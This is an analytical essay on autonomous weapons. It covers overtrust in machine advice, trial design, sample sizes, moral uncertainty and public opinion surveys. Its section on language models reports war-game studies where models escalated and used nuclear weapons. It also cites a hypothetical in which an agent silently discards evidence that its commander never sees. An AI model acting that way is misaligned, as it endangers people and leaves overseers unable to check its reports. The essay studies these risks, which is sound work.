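Human supervision is supposed to combine a machine's speed and vision with a person's judgment about whom to spare. That works only if the supervisor can stick to her own view when the machine is wrong. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments, one with a university sample in a laboratory and a larger one online.

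Participants saw eight pictures in a row, each for 0.65 seconds and each with a symbol marking the place as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which it had been. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times, after a reminder that errors could kill children. The robot warned them that it could be wrong, but they didn't know that its advice was random and that it would disagree with them half the time.

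| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision about killing after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After a disagreement, the online participants did worse than if they had tossed a coin. Someone who is right 65% of the time will be right in most of the cases where a random adviser disagrees, so switching to the adviser's answer usually replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

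The participants could always choose to spare people, because only they could fire the missile. But in nearly two-thirds of disagreements, they acted against their first judgment, sometimes by firing at people they had identified as civilians. They were less likely to change their minds when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as a reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

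Making the machine less humanlike hardly reduced its influence on people. In the laboratory, a robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projected one. Online, people changed their identification in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that gave its opinion only in a text box, compared with 67.9% for the most humanlike robot.

The experiments may exaggerate the danger. The participants weren't trained operators, they had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second, and they received no feedback on their performance. Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't intend to model real targeting. A real system's advice should also be better than chance. If the system is right in most of the cases where it disagrees with its supervisors, those who defer to it will make fewer mistakes.

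Deference is less worrying if the machine can only hold fire, because a supervisor who gives in to every alarm will miss lawful targets but won't kill a civilian on the machine's advice. The risk, raised earlier, is that officers may treat a drone's silence as approval. Both experiments support this worry. Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was worthless.

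On April 2, 2003, a Patriot air-defense system in Iraq misclassified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The operator could have kept the system from firing. According to CNA, the operator could also have seen information identifying the aircraft as friendly, but didn't check it before switching the launchers to their operating mode. The system fired a few seconds later and killed the pilot.

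Supervisors differ in how much they defer to AI. In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias leveled off among those who knew the most. Training supervisors may help, but a short course could lead beginners to trust the machine too much.

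Newer systems may leave the supervisor with less to check. Holbrook's participants had at least seen the pictures themselves. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers agents built on language models that would choose which sensors to consult and which conflicting reports to believe. In one example, a commander asks which of several trucks is carrying a hostage, and the agent picks one because three cameras showed a little blue, like the hostage's clothing. The commander can then spare that truck. But if the agent has discarded a fourth camera that showed the hostage getting into a different truck, the commander may never find out. Davidovic offers a conceptual argument, not an experiment, but training supervisors to be skeptical wouldn't solve the problem she describes.

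### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also let language models choose between restraint and escalation in war games. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run eight invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender.

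These results are alarming if a government plans to ask a chatbot whether to go to war, but they are weak evidence about whether a drone would spare the driver beside the truck. In the games, a model reads about a crisis and chooses a policy for a whole country, whereas today's weapons mostly classify sensor data. The games don't test whether a model can tell a farmer from a soldier or recognize a surrender. A government could use a very cautious model as its strategic adviser and still have drones that can't recognize raised hands.

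Language models could still affect who dies even if they aren't inside a weapon. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system made by the defense company Anduril, relies on a language-model agent. But she quotes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that calls for AI agents in work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) If such an agent recommended targets, a tendency to escalate could get people killed. Nuclear crisis games are also a poor measure of this risk, because they don't test whether the agent would recommend attacking a school.

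### Which comparisons the evidence allows

The most useful battlefield comparison is between remotely piloted drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan. CNA describes a study in which the drones had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents, although many people expected them to harm fewer civilians because they had high-resolution cameras and weapons designed to limit collateral damage. CNA blames a complicated command structure and poor information sharing, and notes that the result applies to that time and setting. Humans made the decisions in both cases, so the study can't show how autonomous weapons would perform, but it is good evidence that better sensors don't guarantee fewer civilian deaths.

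To compare soldiers with autonomous weapons, one would need to know how often each had somebody in its sights, and the public record doesn't contain that number for either. Researchers could make a similar comparison for cars because they knew how far each kind had driven. CNA cites a 2015 study in which early self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary ones, although they were never at fault. (Self-driving cars have improved a great deal since.) The result therefore depends on whether one counts all crashes or only those the car caused. A weapon could likewise follow every rule and still be involved in more deaths than the soldiers it replaced.

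The evidence therefore allows some comparisons of how people act under different conditions. Soldiers reported less misconduct after ethics training, and participants made worse decisions about killing after bad advice from a machine. But the evidence isn't enough to rank soldiers, autonomous weapons and supervised machines by how many people each would spare. CNA recommends that states compare the rates of mistaken attacks directly. It adds that if autonomous weapons made fewer mistaken attacks, using them might count as one of the feasible precautions that the law requires.

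To test whether letting a weapon hold fire would spare more people, researchers need only compare the same attacks with and without that power, but none of the evidence so far comes from such a trial.

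## Which research could settle which part of the dispute

Data could show how often software mistakes a civilian for a fighter, whether commanders check targets less carefully when software can block a mistaken attack, and whether armies attack more when attacks cost less. Data can't settle the moral questions of whether killing by machine violates dignity and whether letting someone die is less bad than killing them.

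Many claims combine a prediction with a value judgment, including the claim that machines would do better than soldiers. Suppose a trial finds that, in the same encounters, soldiers make 10 wrongful attacks and miss 20 lawful targets, while machines make 4 wrongful attacks and miss 90. The machines did better only if a wrongful attack is more than about 12 times as bad as a missed target, which the trial can't establish. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) holds that meaningful human control requires operators to know that a system is reliable and suits its context. Engineers can measure reliability, but deciding how much is enough also requires a value judgment.

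People who disagree about a mixed claim should agree on the standard before anyone collects the data. Otherwise each side can choose its standard after seeing the results.

### What would change people's minds

Supporters of a ban on the full choice have different reasons for it. Those who expect machines to kill more civilians should change their minds if research showed that machines make fewer wrongful attacks than well-trained soldiers in several kinds of terrain, including crowded ones, and that armies using them don't attack more often. Those who object on grounds of dignity have no reason to care about such a result. The roboticists Righetti, Pham and colleagues argue in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) that even if a robot could lawfully decide to kill, allowing it to would undermine "our very notion of humanity". Only another argument could change their minds, perhaps one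 showing that artillery undermines that notion too.

Human Rights Watch (2020) says that even if technology solved some of the problems autonomous weapons pose under humanitarian law, many other concerns would remain, including an arms race and the spread of the weapons to irresponsible states and armed groups. Both of these concerns are predictions, so evidence could in principle count against them.

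People who would allow the full choice if it saves lives should oppose it if realistic trials showed machines wrongly killing more people than soldiers do. Learning that no human had considered the victims wouldn't change their minds. Their position is hard to refute, though, because a failed trial counts only against the machine tested. Welsh (2015), in *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, wants policy to rest on experiments, but adds that if researchers prove a machine can't process moral considerations, they should design one that can. That approach suits engineering, but a policy also needs a limit, such as a required error rate and a prohibition until some machine meets it.

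Research could persuade those who would allow a weapon only the power to hold fire either to give up on that power or to grant the full choice. They should give up on it if it makes commanders so careless that it saves nobody, or if enemies learn to trigger it whenever they like. Good enough evidence about targeting should persuade them to grant the full choice if they withhold it only out of caution, but not if they withhold it because of dignity.

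### The same encounters for soldiers and machines

Researchers could base the missing comparison on drone recordings of real encounters, each stopped when someone had to decide whether to attack. They would give the same footage, intelligence and time limit to four groups: soldiers alone, software alone, soldiers supervising software, and soldiers whose attacks the software can stop. The developers would have to freeze the software beforehand, without ever having trained or tested it on the footage.

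Someone also has to find out who the people in the recordings were. If reviewers only watch the same footage, the study will measure how often each group agrees with the reviewers. The reviewers need evidence from afterward, such as interviews and hospital records. Some cases will remain unresolved, and the researchers should report these separately because they are probably the hardest.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a project funded by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is an early test of this general kind. It put a simulated drone through 215 configurations of a search for military equipment, varying how well concealed the target was, how many civilians were around and how close they stood. The drone's software classified bystanders well and completed most missions, but it often marked targets that had bystanders nearby, even in easy scenarios. Diller and colleagues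 conclude that it shouldn't go anywhere civilians are likely to be. A trial of a block therefore has to test whether the weapon turns away, because recognizing a civilian doesn't guarantee that it will.

Their scoring method could mislead readers, however, because it reports the difficulty of the tests a system passed separately from the share it passed. In their worked example, failing a test of difficulty 30 raises one of the system's scores from 30 to 80, while the pass rate falls from 100% to 50%. Anyone who saw only that score would think the system had done better. A weapons trial should report both the rate of wrongful attack and the rate of mistaken restraint, and leave readers to combine them.

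A soldier watching a recording can't shout a warning, and a drone tested on one can't circle until someone walks clear. Soldiers in a laboratory also aren't afraid of dying, so the test removes one of their main handicaps. Exercises with actors and laser-tag weapons would add noise, movement and exhaustion, but would cost more. Neither method would show how often soldiers spare a sleeping driver out of mercy, because the participants know that nobody will die.

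Researchers could study the power to hold fire more cheaply by running the block on stored footage of past strikes and checking whether it would have called off strikes in time, and whether it would have been right to. This would also avoid an ethical problem with a randomized field trial, in which half the drones would have no working block and a person trying to surrender might die to keep the comparison fair.

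### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks a protected person in a fraction *r* of the encounters where it meets one. The chance of *n* such encounters without an error is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives roughly

*r* = 3/*n*.

If a weapon makes no errors in *n* trials, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no errors, or about 4,750 trials with one error.

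If protected people appear in only 5% of encounters, researchers need an average of 20 encounters to get one trial with a protected person in view.

| What the trial should show | Cases with a protected person | Total encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 1 in 100 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Error rate below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Error rate below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| A 5% error rate differs from a 2.5% rate | 900 per group | 18,000 per group |

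The last row uses the standard formula for comparing two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Showing both groups the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. About 310 are enough if the software fails only on cases where the soldiers also fail, but there is no reduction if their errors are unrelated.

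Software engineers have the same trouble with rare failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) notes that a failure affecting one input in 10,000 may take many thousands of runs to appear. Its method combines random testing with mathematical analysis of the code, and works best when failures cluster in particular kinds of input. The method could help with the rules in a block, but a neural network that reads images is much harder to analyze.

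### Why war breaks the assumptions

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent, that they resemble the weapon's later encounters, and that the error rate stays constant, none of which holds in war.

Scharre (2018), a former Pentagon adviser, warns that a machine's failures can repeat across many systems. If one soldier mistakes an unfamiliar uniform for the enemy's, his comrade may not, but every drone running the same software might. Test scenes can also be too similar to count as independent trials. Suppose the 3,000 trials are really 100 scenes with 30 variations each, and the correlation between results within a scene is 0.2. The usual correction divides the sample by 1 + 29 × 0.2, or 6.8, so the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 440 independent ones. If there are no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is then about 1 in 150 instead of 1 in 1,000.

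A test's overall failure rate also depends on its mix of cases. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes a well-known driving benchmark for adding up failures without explaining how often each type of situation occurs on real roads. Suppose a surrender detector fails on 1% of 900 daytime clips and 20% of 100 nighttime clips. Its overall failure rate is 2.9%, but if half of real surrenders happen at night, the detector will miss 10.5% of them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to re-weight results by how often each situation occurs. The method needs good estimates of those frequencies, and it can't supply a result for a situation that nobody tested.

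Conditions also change after the trial. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) points out that testing before deployment doesn't prevent a system from becoming less accurate over time. New uniforms, snow on the ground or a new gesture of surrender could all reduce its accuracy. Updating the software may fix the problem, but the 3,000 error-free trials will have tested only the old version.

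### Opponents who try to deceive the system

A detector's average error rate is a poor guide to how often it will fail against an enemy who can choose what it sees. A detector that misreads one gesture in 1,000 might misread that same gesture every time, and an enemy who discovers this will keep using it.

A deception trial would give a hostile team the drone's software, several weeks and a reward for each success. Some would try to make armed fighters look protected, so that the drone turns away. Others would look for real surrenders that the drone fails to recognize, such as when people are in smoke or wearing unusual clothing. The researchers would record how long the first success took, how often the trick then worked, and whether it still worked after the developers tried to fix the software. Soldiers should face the same tricks, since people also fall for fake surrenders.

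Much of this research has to be done outdoors, with actors and an unarmed drone. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can't measure physical resistance to adversarial manipulation.

### Whether a block makes commanders careless

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point that is a useful template. In it, 236 cadets identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for young, university-educated members of the public, so results from the public may overstate how readily officers would follow such advice.

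To study a block, researchers would have to reverse the order, so that participants decide first, knowing that software will check their decisions later. They could randomly assign officers to work with no block, with a block, or with a block and a superior who reviews every abort. Each officer would approve or reject a series of proposed strikes, and could open a file of evidence, which would take some time. The researchers would mainly measure how often officers opened the file and how many wrongful strikes they approved.

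This would cover a gap that Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Their design couldn't detect errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. They also suggest experiments with teams, which would suit the question well because a commander, an analyst and a lawyer may each assume somebody else has checked the target.

The trial would cost little because it would need no weapon, no battlefield data and relatively few orders. In the earlier invented example, the block stopped being worthwhile once the number of wrongful orders grew to about four and a half times its original level, raising their share of all orders from 5% to about 19%. Detecting a change that large takes about 80 orders per group, and detecting a doubling of the share to 10% takes about 430. One officer's orders tend to resemble each other, so a careful study would spread the orders over several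 dozen officers per group.

### Whether cheaper attacks mean more attacks

More accurate weapons can still cause more wrongful deaths if they are used more often, so a study of accuracy alone can't settle whether machines would reduce those deaths. If soldiers make 1,000 attacks and 5% are wrongful, there are 50 wrongful attacks. If machines halve that rate but their low cost triples the number of attacks, there are 75.

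An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) warned that autonomous weapons could make it easier to start unnecessary wars because they keep a country's own soldiers off the battlefield. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says studies suggest that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems. Experiments could provide better evidence. Officers and legislators would read about a crisis and choose whether to attack, and only the cost and expected losses would differ between versions. *The Prompt War* (2025) used this method on AI models, running each version 100 times, but asking people who might someday make the decision would be more informative.

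People may act differently in office than they say they would in an experiment, so researchers should also count real attacks. They could compare units that received cheap drones at different times. Armies tend to send new weapons where they expect the most fighting, so drones would seem to increase attacks even if they had no effect. The comparison would be fairer if deliveries were delayed for reasons unrelated to the fighting, such as a factory's shortage of parts. The count should include attacks with every type of weapon, because a drone strike that replaces an artillery barrage may be an improvement.

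### Who could get the data

Sixty thousand encounters would be a lot for a university to collect, but not for an army at war. Ukraine's defense ministry runs Avengers AI Labs, a platform for training military AI. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that systems trained on the platform's data analyze more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month. Ukraine's agreement to share data with Britain covers researchers as well as companies, and Ukraine announced a similar partnership with Germany in April. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) describes a company's plan to train AI on footage from the war. Russia has its own platform, which more than 40 organizations have joined, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026).

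These collections exist to help weapons find targets. Avengers holds more than five million annotated frames, but *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) lists only military objects: tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry and drones. To test a block, someone would have to go back through the footage and label the farmers, medics and surrendering soldiers.

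British companies work inside a secure system and can't download the data, which Ukraine anonymizes and releases after a delay. Independent evaluators could use the same arrangement to send in a test program and take away only the error counts, without seeing where anyone was fighting.

Getting governments to agree is the harder problem, because they have little reason to. An enemy might learn from published results how to trigger the block, and footage of a wrongful attack could become evidence in a war crimes trial. If evaluators need permission to publish, the results they publish will probably be mostly favorable.

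### Research on the moral questions

Research can measure some of the consequences that matter when weighing mistaken attacks against mistaken restraint. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls for research on how civilian harm affects military and political objectives and the prospects for peace. Researchers could also trace what happened after mistaken restraint, including how many spared fighters attacked again and how many people they killed.

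Suppose a wrongful attack kills two people on average, and a mistaken restraint leads to 0.1 deaths. Counting only deaths, *K* is 20 times *S*, so the weapon should attack only if *p* is above about 0.95. Someone who thinks killing is three times as bad as letting die would raise the ratio to 60 and the threshold to about 0.98. But if each mistaken restraint leads to one death instead of 0.1, the ratio counting only deaths falls to 2 and the threshold to 0.67. In this example, the unknown number of deaths from mistaken restraint affects the threshold more than the dispute over whether killing is worse than letting die, so it makes sense to research that number first.

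The remaining part of the dispute is a value judgment. Researchers could ask commanders, lawyers and people from places under attack how many missed rocket crews they would accept to prevent one wrongful attack, and then ask how certain the weapon should be before it attacks. Someone who answers "three" and then demands 99% certainty has contradicted himself, because a 99% threshold means accepting 99 missed crews to prevent one wrongful attack. Showing him the contradiction would give him a reason to reconsider, though it wouldn't settle which answer he should change.

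Matched cases can test a principle in a similar way. One pair could be two attacks with the same evidence, victims and outcome, differing only in whether an officer or software selected the target. A second pair could use the same software and differ only in whether it may pick one truck or anything on the road. A philosopher who thinks machine killing is wrong because nobody considered the victim should say in advance what that principle implies for each case, including the artillery shell. Skerker and colleagues think the wrong begins when a machine is sophisticated enough to count as more than a tool. Their cases could be ten drones, each slightly more capable than the last, and they would have to say roughly where the wrong begins or explain why it doesn't matter that nobody can.

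Comparing matched cases exposes inconsistency, but a consistent principle can still be false. A government may have to decide while it is unsure which principles are true.

An official who is unsure which moral view is right can act on the likeliest one, or she can weigh each view by its probability and by how much it says is at stake. These methods can give opposite answers. In the earlier battle, soldiers would kill ten civilians and a machine would kill one, 100 enemy soldiers would die either way, and *d* was the extra wrong of each killing by machine. Suppose the official thinks there is an 80% chance that *d* is zero and a 20% chance that it is 0.5. If she acts on the likelier view, she sends the machine. If she weighs both, she uses an average *d* of 0.1, which makes sending the machine as bad as 1 + 101 × 0.1, or 11.1, civilian deaths, against 10 for sending the soldiers. She should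 then send the soldiers, even though she thinks the dignity argument is probably wrong. If she gave that argument only a 10% chance, the machine's total would fall to about 6 and she should send the machine.

This method needs a common unit for deaths and indignities, and the views differ on what that unit should be. It also breaks down if, on one view, killing by machine is infinitely bad, because then even a one-in-a-million chance that the view is right would outweigh everything else. Some philosophers instead imagine a parliament in which each view gets seats in proportion to its probability and the members bargain. Members for the dignity view might accept machines that shoot down missiles and machines that block attacks ordered by humans, in return for a ban on machines that select people as targets. Such a bargain needs no common unit, but it isn't clear what rules the parliament should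 follow.

### Earlier research agendas

In 2015, a conference on the future of AI led to a list of research priorities and an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) lists several questions about autonomous weapons: whether they can comply with humanitarian law, whether a ban could be precise and enforceable, how to keep particular people responsible, how to define meaningful human control, and whether the weapons would make governments less reluctant to fight or cause accidental wars.

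Researchers have made the most progress on the concepts. There are now several workable definitions of an autonomous weapon, though states haven't agreed on one. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote a paper on meaningful human control for the 2016 UN talks. According to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, the elements they list include predictable technology, accurate information for the user, and enough time for a human to intervene. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed many ways of assigning responsibility. The empirical questions are mostly still open. Whether a weapon can comply with the law depends heavily on where it is used, and there is little evidence on whether such weapons make war more likely.

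Russell and colleagues also foresaw the statistical problem, noting that the guarantees available for learning systems mostly assumed independent data from a single source and even then needed prohibitively large samples. They raised questions about weapons, but not whether a machine should be able to refuse to attack.

A second agenda, the 2019 roadmap *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, brought together Arkin, who thinks robots could behave better than soldiers, with Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, who campaign against autonomous weapons, as well as Scharre and others. Despite their differences, they agreed that the weapons raise legal, moral and strategic problems, and that AI could improve compliance with the laws of war and reduce harm to non-combatants. Seven years later, nobody has published the comparison that would show whether AI does either.

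Conroy agrees that better compliance is technically possible but worries that too few people are investing in it. Her list includes tests built around the factors that matter under humanitarian law. REBAR is a start on such tests, though it tested a demonstration system rather than a weapon in service.

### Whether the research legitimizes the weapons

Someone who thinks machines should never select people to kill may object to much of this research. A trial with a pass mark implies that a machine could pass. Once one does, its manufacturer can advertise the weapon as ethically tested, and opponents will have to argue against that certification. Developers could also use labeled footage of people surrendering to train weapons to detect people to attack.

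*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns that merging civilian and military AI research will have devastating effects on the field and on trust in it. Battlefield technology can also move into civilian life. According to Antoniuk, the first product of Britain's access to Ukrainian data will protect a defense facility from "protestors and hostile actors".

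Some researchers and organizations pledged not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons around the time the Future of Life Institute published *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018). Russell (2022), in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, proposes a narrower rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill humans, and doesn't object to defense research in general. His rule would permit work on a block that can only stop attacks.

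Welsh replies that AI had military origins and that its researchers have the skills to make weapons less deadly to civilians. The history is a poor argument, since a field with military origins can still decide to stop military work. His point about skills is better, because armies are already buying these weapons, and if independent researchers stay away, the only published error rates will come from the sellers. *REBAR* shows that a test with military funding can produce an unwelcome result. Researchers who dislike both working on these weapons and staying away could follow *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) and use their expertise to help write the rules.

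The objection is stronger against some studies than others. It is a good reason not to build a better target selector just to compare it with soldiers. It is weak against testing whether officers become careless, because that experiment wouldn't improve any weapon and could well reveal a reason not to use one. Trials of a block on firing fall in between. Researchers could reduce the risk by publishing failures as well as successes, keeping the surrender footage away from developers of targeting software, and stating in advance that a machine's success at holding fire is not evidence that it should choose whom to attack.

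## What the public thinks and whether it should count

If part of the dispute over autonomous weapons is a value judgment, perhaps the public should make it. Researchers and campaigners have polled people about these weapons since at least 2013, and have usually found more opposition than support. But the answers depend heavily on the question, and pollsters have asked about weapons that choose whom to kill, not weapons that can choose only to hold fire.

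### Nine countries in 2026

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 adults online in early 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the UK, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. They also said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable.

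Every answer was on a scale from 1 to 7, so the midpoint is 4. These are some of the averages for four of the countries:

| | Germany | France | UK | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.19 |
| Appropriate: identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
| Appropriate: destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 | 4.65 |
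| Agree: machines should never decide about life and death without human control | 6.17 | 6.12 | 6.13 | 6.14 |

Destroying enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the UK. People strongly agreed that machines should never make such decisions, yet on average they were close to neutral about a machine that would make them. The wording may explain some of this, because the question described a "defence system", which sounds protective, and "enemy units", which could mean tanks rather than people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that opposition in principle would matter more if the question described an offensive weapon. About a quarter of participants in Germany, Italy and the UK, and a third in France, gave no opinion on this use.

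Opposition in principle to machines making these decisions was almost unrelated to support for military AI in general. People who scored one point higher on it rated the six uses only 0.01 points lower on average. Belief that AI benefits society (0.45 points higher) and willingness to use military force (0.17 points higher) were much more strongly linked to support. Opposition in principle did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system, but that link was only about a quarter as strong as the link with belief in AI's benefits. These findings are consistent, because someone can oppose letting software kill people and still want it to find evacuation routes.

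People who thought AI was riskier were slightly more supportive of its military uses, perhaps because they feared facing an enemy that has it. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites an older survey, from 2018, that fits this explanation. Support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were developing it too.

Jungherr and colleagues warn that their three statements don't measure opposition that depends on results. To measure that, a survey would have to vary what people expect the weapons to do, such as how many civilians they would kill or whether they would obey the law. The statements may not perfectly isolate opposition on principle either. Someone could call autonomous weapons "morally unacceptable" because he assumes they will kill more civilians, but would change his mind if they killed fewer.

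### Older polls

Earlier polls used blunter questions. In December 2020, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021), 62% opposed using them, 21% were in favor and 17% weren't sure. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned the poll.

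Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, found in 2013 that 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. When she asked people to explain their answers, supporters mostly said they hoped to save American lives, and almost none thought the weapons might reduce war crimes against foreign civilians, according to Good Authority, a politics site. So the people who might have been persuaded that machines could spare more people than soldiers do had hardly encountered that argument.

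These polls are out of date, since they were taken before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT. But the 2026 survey doesn't show that opposition has weakened since then, because its question was different.

### What changes people's minds

In 2016, Michael Horowitz published an early survey experiment on autonomous weapons, in which he gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different information and compared their answers. Without extra information, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Support rose when he described the weapons as more necessary, for example because they would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives.

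In a 2018 study, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but that mentioning such films in the survey didn't significantly increase opposition overall. Campaigners who say "killer robots" may therefore be changing fewer minds than their critics suppose.

The experiment most relevant to sparing people is in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2024). In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp with a drone controlled remotely by a human pilot or one that chose its own targets. When participants weren't told which drone was more likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, only 7% preferred the autonomous one.

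Other groups learned that the risks were equal, that the piloted drone was slightly more likely to make this mistake, or that it was much more likely to. Rosendorf and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios, which imply that roughly 13%, 61% and 66% of these groups, respectively, chose the autonomous drone. A slight advantage in sparing civilians was enough for a majority to choose it. A larger advantage added little, and that difference could easily be chance. About a third of the last group still wanted a human pilot who would make many more mistakes. They may object to autonomous weapons on principle, or they may not have believed the numbers.

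Participants had to choose between two drones and may have found both acceptable, so the 7% figure doesn't show that the other 93% would ban autonomous drones.

Much of the initial dislike seems to come from expecting machines to make more mistakes. When the team asked another 300 Americans to estimate the risk of misidentification, the respondents put it at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone. One participant in the main experiment explained that a human "can make the moral choice not to fire".

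Telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful killings made no significant difference to their choice. People who cared more about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many set that concern aside when the drone was less likely to hit civilians. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 41% thought that being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a human pilot, but 71% saw no difference in dignity.

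A newer experiment suggests that this isn't limited to Americans. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a study that the same team ran with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

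All these participants received the error rates as facts. A government can't do the same with a real weapon until someone has measured them.

### Soldiers, AI researchers and people under attack

In Carpenter's 2013 survey, 73% of active-duty military personnel opposed autonomous weapons, a higher share than among the public. Campaigners like this figure because soldiers know what war involves. But it is 13 years old, and unless the survey deliberately recruited extra troops, it is based on very few people, since only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty.

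*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers. It found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 6% for military logistics, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their own organization decided to work on such weapons. Only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The survey also didn't ask whether researchers would work on software that can only stop an attack.

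The biggest gap in the opinion research concerns people who live where armies use these weapons. Bode et al. (2024), in *Cross cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, note that opinion studies generally cover single countries, mostly Western ones. The 2026 survey left out Ukraine and other active war zones. A resident of Kharkiv might want autonomous drones to stop a Russian advance and also be terrified of Russian ones. A survey there should cover both views, because support for a weapon only when one's own side uses it is weak evidence that the weapon is acceptable.

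### A question about holding fire

None of these studies asked about a weapon that can only hold fire, which poses a problem even for arguments based on public revulsion. Mark Gubrud, who campaigns for robot arms control, wanted to use the "almost universal repugnance" at machines deciding to kill to build a movement to ban them. But in ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, he concedes that a missile able to abort when it detects people near its target would seem to be an improvement under humanitarian law, even though the machine would in effect be deciding whether to kill.

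A survey could find out whether the repugnance extends to this case by asking:

> A commander has ordered a drone to destroy an enemy vehicle. The radio link has failed, so nobody can call the drone back. Its software can call off the attack if it detects someone surrendering, but it cannot choose a target or start an attack. It will miss some surrenders. It will also call off some attacks by mistake, and people may die as a result. Should the drone have this software, or should it carry out the attack as ordered?

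Another group would read about a drone that also picks its own targets. If people accept the first drone and reject the second, they object to machines choosing whom to kill. Other versions would change how often the software makes each kind of mistake. Finally, researchers would ask everyone who said no whether they would still object if the software never made a mistake. Those who would are objecting on principle. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% support takes about 385 people per version, so the survey would be cheap.

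### The Martens clause

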